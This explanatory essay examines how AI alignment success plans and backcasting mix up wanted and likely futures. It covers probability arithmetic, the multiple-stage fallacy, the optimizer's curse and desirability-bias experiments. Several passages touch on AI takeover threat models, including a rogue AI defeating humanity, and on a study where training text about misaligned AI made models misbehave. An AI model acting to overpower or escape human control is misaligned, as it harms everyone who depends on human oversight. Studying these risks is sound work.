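# Confusing the desirable with the plausible in AI alignment planning

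## What backcasting and success scenarios are, and how wanted, possible and likely differ

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. Some people in this field and in the policy debate around it write success plans, which start from a wanted outcome and describe how to reach it. One example is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit. In its story, the American and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project says this is a recommendation, not a prediction, but also considers it "plausible enough to aim for."

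A reader of such a plan has to judge both whether the future it describes is worth aiming at and how likely that future is. If a goal is unlikely to be reached, that is a reason to aim at something else. But a goal isn't likely just because it is worth pursuing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, publicly distinguishes what he recommends from what he expects. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, while his plan proposes roughly a decade of slower development. When he discussed the plan on Lawfare's podcast, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it, but he still recommended it. Readers may find the distinction harder to keep in mind because the same group had earlier used the same step-by-step narrative form for a forecast,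 *AI 2027*.

### Possible, plausible, probable, preferable

A future is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if it could credibly come about, which means judging whether it passes a threshold, without giving a number. It is probable if its chance is high (above one half, say), which calls for a numerical estimate. It is preferable if somebody wants it more than the alternatives, so anyone who calls a future preferable should say who prefers it.

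Take an invented harbour city in 2040, whose council wants fewer cars.

| Statement about the city in 2040 | Possible | Plausible | Probable | Preferable to the council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns a car | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Car ownership is a tenth higher than today | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A flood has closed the tram network for a year | yes | yes | no | no |
| Every household has separately decided to buy a fourth car | yes | no | no | no |
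| Every journey across the city takes no time at all | no | no | no | yes |

Logically, anything probable must also be possible. But a future can be probable without seeming plausible, because a person may dismiss it if nobody has yet told them a believable story about it.

"Plausible" causes the most trouble. *Beyond the Crises* (Wilkinson and Robinson, 2010), a pair of lectures, explains how futures researchers use such words. Angela Wilkinson, who had spent nearly ten years on the oil company Shell's scenario team, said that scenario work relies on "lexicon, rather than mathematics" to mark which stories deserve attention. She had shown an audience in Kiel two different stories of the world after the financial crisis, and they found both equally plausible. That answer is reasonable because an audience can call any number of rival futures plausible, even though the probabilities of mutually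 exclusive futures cannot add up to more than 100%. A success plan called plausible might therefore have a 40% chance or a 1% chance.

Wilkinson also described the opposite mistake. In the run-up to the crisis, the UK's financial regulator wrote a scenario for stress-testing, then dropped it as too improbable. Wilkinson sees scenarios as useful for thinking through an uncomfortable "what if", and a low probability as a poor reason to drop one.

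### Where backcasting comes from

Backcasting means choosing a wanted future, then working back to the steps that would lead to it. It came out of an argument about energy. In *Energy Strategy* (1976), the physicist Amory Lovins compared two paths the United States might follow over fifty years. His "hard" path continued federal policy, with rapid growth in coal, oil, gas and nuclear power and 450 to 800 reactors by 2000. In most official projections, yearly energy demand rose from about 75 quadrillion BTU to between 130 and 170 quadrillion by 2000. On his "soft" path, demand reached about 95 quadrillion and then fell, and small-scale renewable sources met virtually all of it by 2025.

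Lovins objected to the planning method behind the hard path as much as to the reactors. He argued that planners who look forward "one power station at a time" turn a trend into destiny, while a planner who "works backward from a strategic goal" can find a path that nobody would see by looking forward. But he did not clearly separate whether a path was plausible from whether it was preferable. He called the growth of soft technologies in his diagram "plausible and realistic" if they had aggressive support, conceded that the curve was not definitive, and then said it was largely enough to ask which path seemed preferable up to 2000. Most of the article, though, is about costs and engineering.

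In *Soft vs hard energy paths*, a collection of ten critical essays, Ian Forbes titled his reply to Lovins "A Time for Realism". Decades later, Lovins's institute, RMI, wrote that US energy use had closely matched the soft-path graph but that the country still relied on fossil fuels. So the future Lovins wanted had roughly arrived for energy demand but not for supply. We can't tell from one case whether working backward helped.

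John B. Robinson named the method backcasting. Robinson (1982), in *Energy backcasting*, proposed that analysts set policy goals and then determine how to meet them, an idea he credited to Lovins. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, extended the method to changes 20 to 100 years away. He wrote that it was distinguished by a concern with "how desirable futures can be attained" rather than with which futures are likely. The analyst determines objectives, turns them into goals and targets, describes the present system, specifies the outside variables, builds the scenarios and then studies their impacts. The result is a finding about physical feasibility and a list of the policies required, which together describe what is possible in the sense used above.

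The Swedish researcher K. H. Dreborg wrote the other standard account, "Essence of Backcasting", in 1996. The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012) explains that the approach was a reaction against forecasting, and that Dreborg held that its scenarios must reflect solutions to a stated social problem. He saw a vision of the future more as a way to show policymakers how much freedom they have to act than as a frame for drafting particular measures.

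*Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) applies the method to Denmark's Region of Zealand, which has 17 municipalities. It sets the goal that by 2050 the region should run entirely on renewable energy from within its borders. Demand was 96 petajoules in 2008 and was expected to reach 187 by 2050 without intervention, 58 more than the 129 that local renewable sources could supply. Efficiency measures, properly implemented, could cut demand to 75 petajoules. The local supply then looks sufficient, although losses in converting one form of energy to another complicate the comparison.

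This arithmetic is relevant to conditional success, the chance of reaching the goal if people carry out the plan, but not to execution probability, the chance that they carry it out. Damsø and colleagues acknowledge that the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to enact the plan.

Energy is unusually well suited to this approach. The Cynefin Co points out that even where political support is uncertain, scientists and engineers can determine objectively whether the technical steps are feasible. Alignment planners have less to go on, because the technical step can only be estimated. 80,000 Hours describes the view behind Kokotajlo's plan as "probably solvable with enough time". An alignment plan can therefore be in doubt on technical feasibility as well as on execution, which was the main doubt about the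 Zealand plan.

### Forecasts, exploratory scenarios and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts futures studies by what the user wants to know. Futures researchers have proposed many other ways of sorting them, but this one is the most useful here.

Users who want to know what will happen need a forecast, such as Kokotajlo's estimate of 2028, or a "what-if" study of what follows from a specified event. Users who want to know what can happen need exploratory scenarios, which describe futures that could follow from present conditions, whether or not anyone wants them. Börjeson and colleagues divide these into external scenarios, about forces the user does not control, and strategic scenarios, about the consequences of the user's own choices. GO-Science, the UK government's science office, wrote exploratory scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, combining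 six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures.

A third group of users already has a target and wants to know how to reach it. They need a normative scenario, a description of a future that its authors chose because they want it or because it meets a target. Börjeson and colleagues call the scenario preserving if adjustments to the present system would be enough to reach the target, and transforming if the system prevents reaching it. Backcasting is the usual method for transforming scenarios. Success plans for AI are normative scenarios that include the steps for reaching the target. In AI policy, they often rest on a theory of victory, which combines a stated end condition that counts as winning with a strategy that its proponents say will bring it about.

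A single study can mix these types, as Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge. The Zealand plan is a normative study, but it includes an ordinary forecast, the 187 petajoules. Mixing does no harm as long as readers can tell which question each sentence answers. It misleads when someone takes an account of how a target could be reached as evidence about what will happen.

### The case for starting from the wanted future

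The main argument for backcasting is still Lovins's argument about extrapolation. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, generalize it by arguing that deliberate choices can create a desirable future that was not the most likely one given past and present conditions. An analyst who looks only for the most likely future will miss it. Recent advocates distinguish desirable futures from likely ones and openly accept that a desirable future may be unlikely. Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, describe backcasting as reversing the usual habit of putting feasibility before desirability and considering futures that people would like "even if they do not seem so likely in the present".

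APA Blog's *Backcasting* (2026) observes that a scenario also becomes more likely if enough people work towards it. Forecasts can have the same effect, which is why Lovins called extrapolation a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a utility that expects demand to double builds power stations to meet it, and then needs customers for the electricity.

In his half of the 2010 lectures, Robinson went further and questioned whether probability belongs in the discussion at all. He had led the scenarios chapter in one of the UN climate panel's assessments. He distinguished uncertainty about how likely an event is, uncertainty about how far a scientist trusts a statement, and uncertainty that comes from choice. For social and economic systems, which are full of people with intentions, he thought likelihood was "not a very useful concept" and that the useful question was where people want to go.

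This is persuasive for a community deciding about its own affairs, but much weaker when somebody else makes the choice. In *AI 2040*, two governments make the decisive choices. For a researcher or donor outside those governments, each choice is an event with some chance of happening, and a prediction about it can be wrong. Someone who must divide money between this plan and a fallback needs at least a rough estimate of that chance, which backcasting does not provide. Wilson and colleagues, who favour the method, compare it with decision analysis and note that uncertainties "underpin the approach" and are "not addressed" by it.

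### When a higher probability is a distortion

Suppose a group puts the chance of a wanted future at 10% in the morning, spends the day writing out the steps to it, and says 25% in the evening. The rise may be sound. An engineer may have shown that local supply covers demand, or an official with the power to act may have promised to do so. The group may also have assumed that no route existed and then found one, which corrects an earlier mistake even though nothing in the world has changed. Any part of the rise without such a source is a distortion, because hours of work, vivid detail and fondness for the result are not evidence. As a rough check, the group can give the day's findings to an informed outsider who took no part in the exercise and has no stake in the outcome. If the outsider's estimate stays at 10%, the group needs to explain the 15-point rise. An honest exercise can also lower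 the figure, if working backward from the goal reveals a step that nobody can take.

In what Robinson calls second-order backcasting, participants state their goals, build a scenario, compare it with the goals, and repeat these steps until the two agree. They look for a way to get there only afterwards. This is a sensible way to find out what people want, but it doesn't test how likely the scenario is, because participants stop when they like the future they see.

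Psychologists have names for several similar errors. Desirability bias is judging an outcome more likely than is warranted because one wants it. Optimism bias is the broader error of expecting better outcomes than the evidence or the later record supports, whatever the cause. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate a task's time or cost despite knowing that similar tasks overran. None is quite the same as the distortion described here, which could in principle arise for an outcome nobody wants, if spelling out the steps were enough to make it feel likely.

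Planners can use several methods to check for these errors. In reference class forecasting, they predict a project's result from the recorded results of similar finished projects. In a premortem, they suppose that the plan has failed and explain why. In a Delphi study, organisers survey experts in several rounds and report the group's answers back between rounds. If they ask how desirable and how probable an outcome is, they can see whether the experts who most want it also most expect it.

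## The probability arithmetic of a plan that assumes success

A success plan can fail because nobody carries it out, or because people carry it out and it doesn't work. Its chance of success is therefore the product of two numbers:

P(success by this plan) = P(people carry out the plan) × P(the plan reaches its goal, if they do)

The first factor is the probability that the plan is carried out, and the second is the probability that it succeeds if it is carried out. Kokotajlo's estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt *AI 2040* concerns the first factor. Finding a flaw in one of a plan's technical steps lowers the estimate of the second.

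An invented plan has six steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones worked. If the plan is carried out, its chance of success is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If the people with the necessary power have a 30% chance of carrying it out, its overall chance of success is 0.30 × 0.26, or about 8%. The plan will probably fail even though each step will probably work if the earlier ones do. People often miss this. One version of the mistake is what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

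The world might reach the goal some other way. Suppose a second, independent route has a 10% chance of working. The chance that both routes fail is 0.92 × 0.90, or 83%, so the chance that at least one works is 17%. If the routes are not independent, that chance could be as low as 10% (if the first works only when the second does) or as high as 18% (if they never both work).

The same plan yields three probabilities, 26%, 8% and 17%, and the relevant one depends on the reader. A government deciding whether to adopt the plan should use the 26%, because its decision largely determines whether anyone carries out the plan. A donor with no influence over that decision should use the 8%, and someone who wants to know whether the world will reach the goal at all should use the 17%.

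### Steps that succeed or fail together

The 26% depends on the phrase "given that the earlier ones worked". If the planner had instead given each step an 80% chance without assuming that the earlier ones worked, those six numbers would not determine the chance that all six steps work. It could be as high as 80%, if the steps all work in the same cases, or as low as zero, if every case has at least one failed step, though not always the same one.

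Steps in a real plan often depend on the same factor. Suppose each step depends on how capable governments turn out to be. In half of possible worlds they are capable and each step has a 95% chance of success; in the other half each has a 65% chance. Each step's average chance is still 80%, but all six steps succeed 74% of the time in the first kind of world and 8% in the second, so the joint chance is 41%. With a 30% chance of execution, the plan succeeds 12% of the time.

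The estimate rises from 26% to 41% because each success is evidence that governments are capable. After five steps have worked, the probability that they are capable has risen from 50% to 87%, so the sixth step has a 91% chance of working. A planner who still gives it 80% is using today's estimate, which doesn't account for the first five successes.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this kind of error during the 2016 US primaries. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, given him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put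 the chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky conceded that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already won four stages would still face even odds at the fifth and sixth. An invented example shows how both points can be true. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that Trump's support is solid, which would give him a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that it is soft, which would give him a 45% chance. Before the first stage, the forecaster would put his chance of passing any given stage at 50% and his chance of passing all six at 8%. After four wins, the same forecaster would put his chance of passing the other two at 68%, close to the market's figure.

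Yudkowsky describes the "multiple-stage fallacy" as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying them, which makes the outcome look very unlikely. He identifies three errors in it. First, people use absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones, and even those who know better do not update enough when they only imagine the earlier stages succeeding. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass Silver's sixth stage. Third, they prefer middling probabilities. If an event with a 90% chance is divided into ten stages, each needs a probability of about 99%. Someone who thinks it overconfident to go above 90% for any stage will get 35% overall, and a motivated sceptic can always lower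 the result by adding more stages.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason in this way, but Jeff Kaufman, one of the people he had criticized, disagreed. Kaufman had estimated the odds of success for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one. He replied to Yudkowsky that his figures were conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method's results before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted someone from the discussion under Kaufman's Facebook post who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and recalled that its top forecasters broke predictions into stages all the time. Another commenter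 explained why Kaufman might still have gone wrong. By Kaufman's figures, freezing and storage had about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would change nearly all the later estimates.

The exchange does not show which method is more accurate, because nobody in it scored forecasts made with and without stages. Multiplying the probabilities is correct when each one is conditional on the earlier stages, so the disagreement is about whether people can supply such probabilities.

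Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method to AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They counted artificial general intelligence (AGI) as transformative if it could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated probabilities for ten conditions, including new algorithms (60%), running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker (16%), and no derailing war (70%) or depression (95%). The product of all ten is 0.4%. They acknowledged that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their conditions were generic enough to cover alternative routes. They also made their probabilities conditional, assuming, for instance, that a world on course for such AI would build chip factories far faster than today and run a higher risk of war.

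Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did condition their estimates. Whether they conditioned far enough is harder to judge, because small changes in the inputs have such large effects. Their answer of 0.4% corresponds to a geometric average of 58% for each of the ten conditions. The judges of the contest they had entered held views ranging from about 10% to about 45%, which would need averages of 79% and 92%. The essay's individual estimates date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how modest disagreements about ten conditions can multiply into a hundredfold disagreement about the result.

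Someone reviewing a success plan can make Silver's mistake by dividing the plan into more and more steps until it looks hopeless. The plan's author can make the opposite mistake by listing only three steps where there are ten. A useful check on the six-step plan is to ask what a newspaper would report the day after the fifth step worked, and only then estimate the probability of the sixth.

### Whether survival or ruin needs many things to go right

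A risk model is conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Joseph Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI as an example of a conjunctive model. Sceptics about AI risk like conjunctive models, since each added condition lowers the chance of disaster.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, reverses this in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that survival requires many things to go right. The state of the world must allow somebody to deploy AGI safely, which includes giving a leading organisation enough time. Researchers must solve technical alignment and notice every lethal problem early enough to deal with it. The first organisation to reach AGI must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and must not leak the technology. Soares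 put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

Soares also raised the objection that this looks like the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He answers that the conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. Listing more problems cannot reduce that chance below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks the evidence points to low competence, and cites the US government's early response to COVID. In terms of the six-step example, he accepts that there are two kinds of world but doubts that we live in the better one.

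In the replies, the blogger titotal pointed out that the model assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is weak enough for AGI to surpass it easily, and gave the game of Go as an example. Another commenter said the model left out ways for things to go well, such as a warning shot followed by a huge effort to avert disaster. Both criticisms are that the list is incomplete, which is Yudkowsky's second error.

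In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give survival the opposite structure, in which humanity survives if any one of four "survival stories" comes true: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. They conclude that a chance of destruction of at least 5% is hard to avoid without great confidence in particular survival stories.

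A shared cause of failure makes a plan that needs every step more likely to succeed, but it also makes a set of backups more likely to fail together. Suppose each of the four safeguards fails half the time on average, but fails 80% of the time in a badly run world and 20% in a well run one, with the two worlds equally likely. All four then fail 21% of the time, more than three times the 6.25% expected if their failures were independent. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier failures, but whoever fills in the numbers still has to lower the estimated chance that the later safeguards work.

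In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, criticises the 2.6% chance of catastrophe that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. Harms objects that the blogger gives standard training methods about a 70% chance of producing aligned AI, then reuses some of the same arguments to support a later stage that matters only if those methods have failed. He quotes the blogger's defence that several controversial steps are a fair reason for doubt, and that Trump's case was different because someone who passed the first three stages would very likely pass them all. Harms also shows how easily multiplying stages can produce an alarming figure. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and each year gets a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival, the chance of catastrophe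 is 63%.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that anyone can write any event as a string of "ands" or of "ors". The logical form therefore settles very little. Most of Soares's conditions concern a single route, in which somebody builds AGI and aligns it. He acknowledges other routes, such as emulating a human brain first, but is pessimistic about them. He differs from Cappelen and colleagues over how much probability to give those other routes, not over structure.

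Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is less arbitrary for a success plan, because its author has named the steps. The product is the probability that the plan works as written, but only a lower limit on the chance of reaching the goal by any route.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

Even an unbiased planner will tend to overestimate the chance of success of the plan they rate highest. Suppose three plans each have a true chance of 20%, and the planner's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The estimates might be 14%, 19% and 29%. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually one whose error raised it. On average, the chosen plan's estimate is 28%, although its true chance is 20%.

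*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. With three equally good options, the overstatement averages 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction fixed a simulation error and raised the overstatement for true values one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. For plans with true chances of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the same 10-point errors, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates the chosen plan by about five points. The problem gets worse as more plans are compared. If thirty plans all have a true chance of 20%, the best-looking one will appear to have a chance of about 40%.

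The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse affects the estimate and that the choice itself may still be good. He also describes a version with a decision at each of many branches, where picking the better-looking option every time inflates the estimated value of the whole tree. Something similar can happen within a single plan. Suppose the planner in the six-step example chooses between two equally good methods at each step, both with a true 80% chance of success and both estimated with a 10-point error. The chosen methods will have an average estimate of 86%. Multiplying the estimates across the six steps gives the plan a 39% chance of success, when its true chance is still 26%.

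Backward planning seems especially prone to the optimizer's curse. A planner working back from a goal may discard dozens of routes before writing one up, and a reader who sees only the finished plan cannot tell how many were tried. Wishful thinking may further inflate the plan's estimated chance of success, but the curse would affect even a planner who did not care which plan was chosen.

The usual Bayesian remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind, giving less weight to less reliable estimates. If true chances vary around 20% with a standard deviation of five points, an estimate with a standard error of 10 points gets a weight of one fifth, and the winning 28% becomes 22%. The planner needs to know roughly how often similar plans succeed and how much their chances vary, but alignment planners mostly have to guess at both.

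### Planning only for the worlds where success is possible

Some people defend an optimistic assumption without claiming that it is probable. They argue that if the assumption is false, we lose whatever we do, so we may as well plan as though it were true.

A plan that assumes success can be sound. When someone compares two actions, the worlds in which neither makes any difference don't affect the comparison. The difference in expected value is the difference within the winnable worlds multiplied by the probability of those worlds, so the same action comes out ahead whether that probability is 90% or 9%. Similarly, if a patient has one of two diseases and only one is treatable, the doctor should treat that one even if it is the less likely diagnosis, but should not tell the family that the patient will probably recover.

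For the same reason, a plan that will probably fail can be the best one available. If reaching the goal is worth 100 units, the 8% plan has an expected value of 8. A safer plan with a 25% chance of a partial result worth 20 has an expected value of 5. A planner can choose the 8% plan and still say openly that it has an 8% chance of success.

The reasoning fails if other actions would have mattered in the worlds that the planner ignores. In the running example, there is a 70% chance that nobody carries out the plan, and those worlds are not necessarily lost. Suppose there is money for only one project, and the alternative is a fallback with a 50% chance of a partial result worth 30. The fallback has an expected value of 15, nearly twice that of the 8% plan. A planner who assumes execution will compare 26 with 15 and wrongly fund the plan.

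Yudkowsky, who by 2022 thought human survival very unlikely, objected that people don't stop at one convenient assumption. They meet one unpleasant fact after another, and each time decide they may as well assume it away, since they would be doomed if it were true. If a plan rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. He argued that an expected-value argument could justify making such an assumption once at most, and that people who reason this way rarely count how many they have made. He also argued that these plans do damage in the worlds they ignore, since desperate schemes take resources from better work and often cause harm.

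A reader can accept the advice to keep count without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism, but his own warning about multiplying stages applies to that count. If all five assumptions follow from a single fact, such as governments taking the risk seriously, the chance that all five hold could be as high as 50%. He also claimed, more speculatively, that if humanity survives, it will probably be through luck nobody had specified, and that people who kept an accurate view of their situation will be best placed to use it. That is plausible, but his only evidence was general experience of difficult projects.

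### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

The arithmetic so far assumes that what people say about the probability of success does not change it. Lovins complained that energy forecasts sometimes affect the outcomes they predict, and advocates of backcasting hope to use the same effect by publicising a future they want.

Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of success if everyone expects it to fail, and each percentage point in the public forecast adds half a point to the real chance because donors and officials become more willing to join. A forecast of 10% is then accurate, since 5% plus half of 10% is 10%. If the planners announce 40%, the real chance rises to 25%, still 15 points below their forecast. This effect gives planners a motive to exaggerate, but it does not make the exaggerated forecast accurate.

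More than one forecast can be accurate when the outcome depends on what people expect. If two governments will each sign a treaty only if they expect the other to sign, then "both will sign" and "neither will sign" each come true when both governments believe it. A vivid success plan could help by shifting their expectations from "neither" to "both", but only if the governments read and believe it, and only if expectations were the main obstacle. A forecast can also defeat itself, because officials who hear that success is 90% likely may cut the budget that made it likely.

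Publishing a hopeful forecast about AI could also make it more likely to come true, because developers train language models on text that includes discussion of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such discussion. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The experiment is good evidence that descriptions of AI behaviour can influence AI behaviour, at least in fairly small models. It is much weaker evidence for publishing hopeful forecasts, since the researchers deliberately increased the share of such documents in the training data, and a published plan would be a tiny part of that data. Developers who want the benefit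 can also add the documents directly, without anyone having to believe an inflated probability.

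## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier

The probabilities in a success plan usually come from people who want the plan to succeed. If wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier, all those probabilities may be too high. Psychologists have tested this effect since the 1950s, mostly with card games and sports.

### Why a correlation proves little

People who hope for an outcome usually expect it more than other people do. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters thought he would win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters thought Hoover would. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) points out that such figures don't show that hope caused the expectation. Some voters may back a candidate because they expect him to win, and others may know something about him that makes them both like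 him and expect him to win. An AI researcher who has seen a safety technique work in tests likewise has good reason to both favour it and expect it to work again. Surveys that ask experts what they want and what they expect have the same problem.

Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning which outcome each participant wants. For example, they might toss a coin to decide whether a participant gets paid if the red team wins or if the white team wins. On average, the two groups then know the same amount about the teams, so a difference in their forecasts must come from the payment. Participants also must not be able to influence the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win a race may train harder, and is then right to expect a better result.

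### The marked-card design

The oldest experiment of this kind is by Marks (1951), who had children draw from packs with a known share of picture cards. Drawing a picture card gained a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would gain them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin (1953) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found a much smaller gap. Across all packs, they expected a picture card 61% of the time when it would gain them a point and 48% of the time when it would lose them one.

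In these early versions, the experimenter who asked for the prediction also knew which card the participant wanted, and could have hinted at an answer. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, removed that problem. Their version works like this:

1. The participant starts with $3 and learns that there will be 30 decks of ten cards. Each card in a deck has one of two marks, such as Z or Y.
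2. A screen that the experimenter can't see shows what each mark is worth. Depending on the deck, drawing a Z adds $1, changes nothing or costs $1. Drawing a Y never changes anything.
3. The experimenter announces how many of the ten cards have each mark. The number of Zs is between three and seven.
4. The participant predicts which mark will come up. A correct prediction earns 25 cents, whatever the card itself is worth.
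5. The experimenter shuffles the deck, draws a card and puts it aside face down. Nobody learns any results until the participant has made all 30 predictions.

The best strategy is to predict the more common mark every time and ignore the dollar. The 15 students instead predicted the critical mark (Z in this example) 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it was worth nothing and 38% when it would cost them a dollar. The gap was widest for decks split five and five, where a hopeful guess is as likely to be right as any other.

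### "It will happen" and "it is 60% likely"

Krizan and Windschitl looked for every experiment in which researchers had varied how much participants wanted an outcome they could not control. They found 17 reports and averaged the results that were reported in enough detail.

| What participants forecast | What they were asked | Samples | Participants | Average effect of desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
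| Games of chance | Which outcome will happen | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio of 2.26 |
| Games of chance | How likely an outcome is | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and similar events | How likely an outcome is | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if half of the participants would predict an outcome when they don't want it, about 69% would predict it when they do. Paying or urging people to be accurate barely reduced this sizeable effect, though few studies tested that. When people instead estimated how likely the outcome was, the effect disappeared in games of chance and was small for contests. Even that small effect may be overstated, because Krizan and Windschitl left out two experiments that found no significant effect but did not report enough data to include.

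The zero effect in games of chance offers limited reassurance about alignment planning. If the experimenter has just said that four of the ten cards have a Z, a participant asked for a probability can repeat 40%. People judging whether an alignment plan will work have no stated odds to repeat.

To explain the gap, Windschitl and colleagues proposed "biased guessing": people judge the evidence fairly realistically, but when an answer feels like a guess, they guess in the direction they hope for. To test this, they replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion is louder, and paid some participants a dollar if the whale was the right answer. Most people have at least a vague idea about whales and lions, and the payment made no significant difference. Participants chose the answer tied to the money 58% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 52% when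 it would cost them one. With nearly impossible questions, such as which of two unfamiliar names belonged to the inventor of the lava lamp, the figures were 48% and 31%.

They then went back to cards, asking some participants to choose a mark and others to move a slider between the two marks to show how likely each was. Among those who chose, the gap between wanted and unwanted cards was 35 percentage points. On the slider it was five points, which just missed statistical significance. The two conditions had only 46 students in total, so desire may still have a small effect on stated likelihoods. In a final experiment, participants gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" about each card, and desire affected only the hunch.

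### When people also lack knowledge

Card players know the odds but can't know the result, because chance decides it (aleatory uncertainty). A trivia question already has a fixed answer, which the participant doesn't know (epistemic uncertainty). Most forecasts that matter involve both kinds of uncertainty. *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, 2022) tested such forecasts by racing toy cars.

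In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 53 students to a blue or a yellow team and promised a snack to those whose team won often enough. Before each race, the students could handle the two cars and look for signs of speed. When the cars were evenly matched, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time, compared with 43% for students on the blue team. When one car was clearly better, the gap was eight percentage points or less.

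The biased-guessing account implied that chance would give people an excuse to be hopeful, so the researchers ran some races on a smooth track and others over random bumps and obstacles. The bumps made no significant difference to the bias. In a second task, an online game between two robots, adding a random element increased the bias only slightly. Across all the studies, desire shifted predictions by an average of 1.11 standard deviations, a large effect that appeared even where chance played almost no part. Biased guessing may therefore explain the card results, but the bias doesn't require randomness, and having closely balanced evidence seems to matter more.

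In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues compared people's predictions about real contests with their judgments of which outcome was more likely. In one study, 269 students watched a video of a college basketball game after a coin toss had decided which team's win would earn them a candy bar. The video stopped with ten seconds left and one point between the teams. 75% of students named their own team when asked which would win, but only 49% did when asked which was more likely to win. Logically, both questions should get the same answer, because the team more likely to win is the one to predict.

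In another study, students followed an obstacle race between two athletes, one of whom led throughout. Of the students asked to predict the winner, 82% chose the athlete they had been given. Of those asked who was more likely to win, 68% did. Desire affected both answers, but the difference between them came entirely from students given the athlete in second place. Among these students, 82% of those asked for a prediction chose their own athlete, compared with only 44% of those asked about likelihood. Park and colleagues think people hear a request for a prediction as partly a request for a hunch, and a question about likelihood as a request to assess the evidence. In a separate survey, people did interpret the two questions that way, though the difference was modest.

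### Desire or attention?

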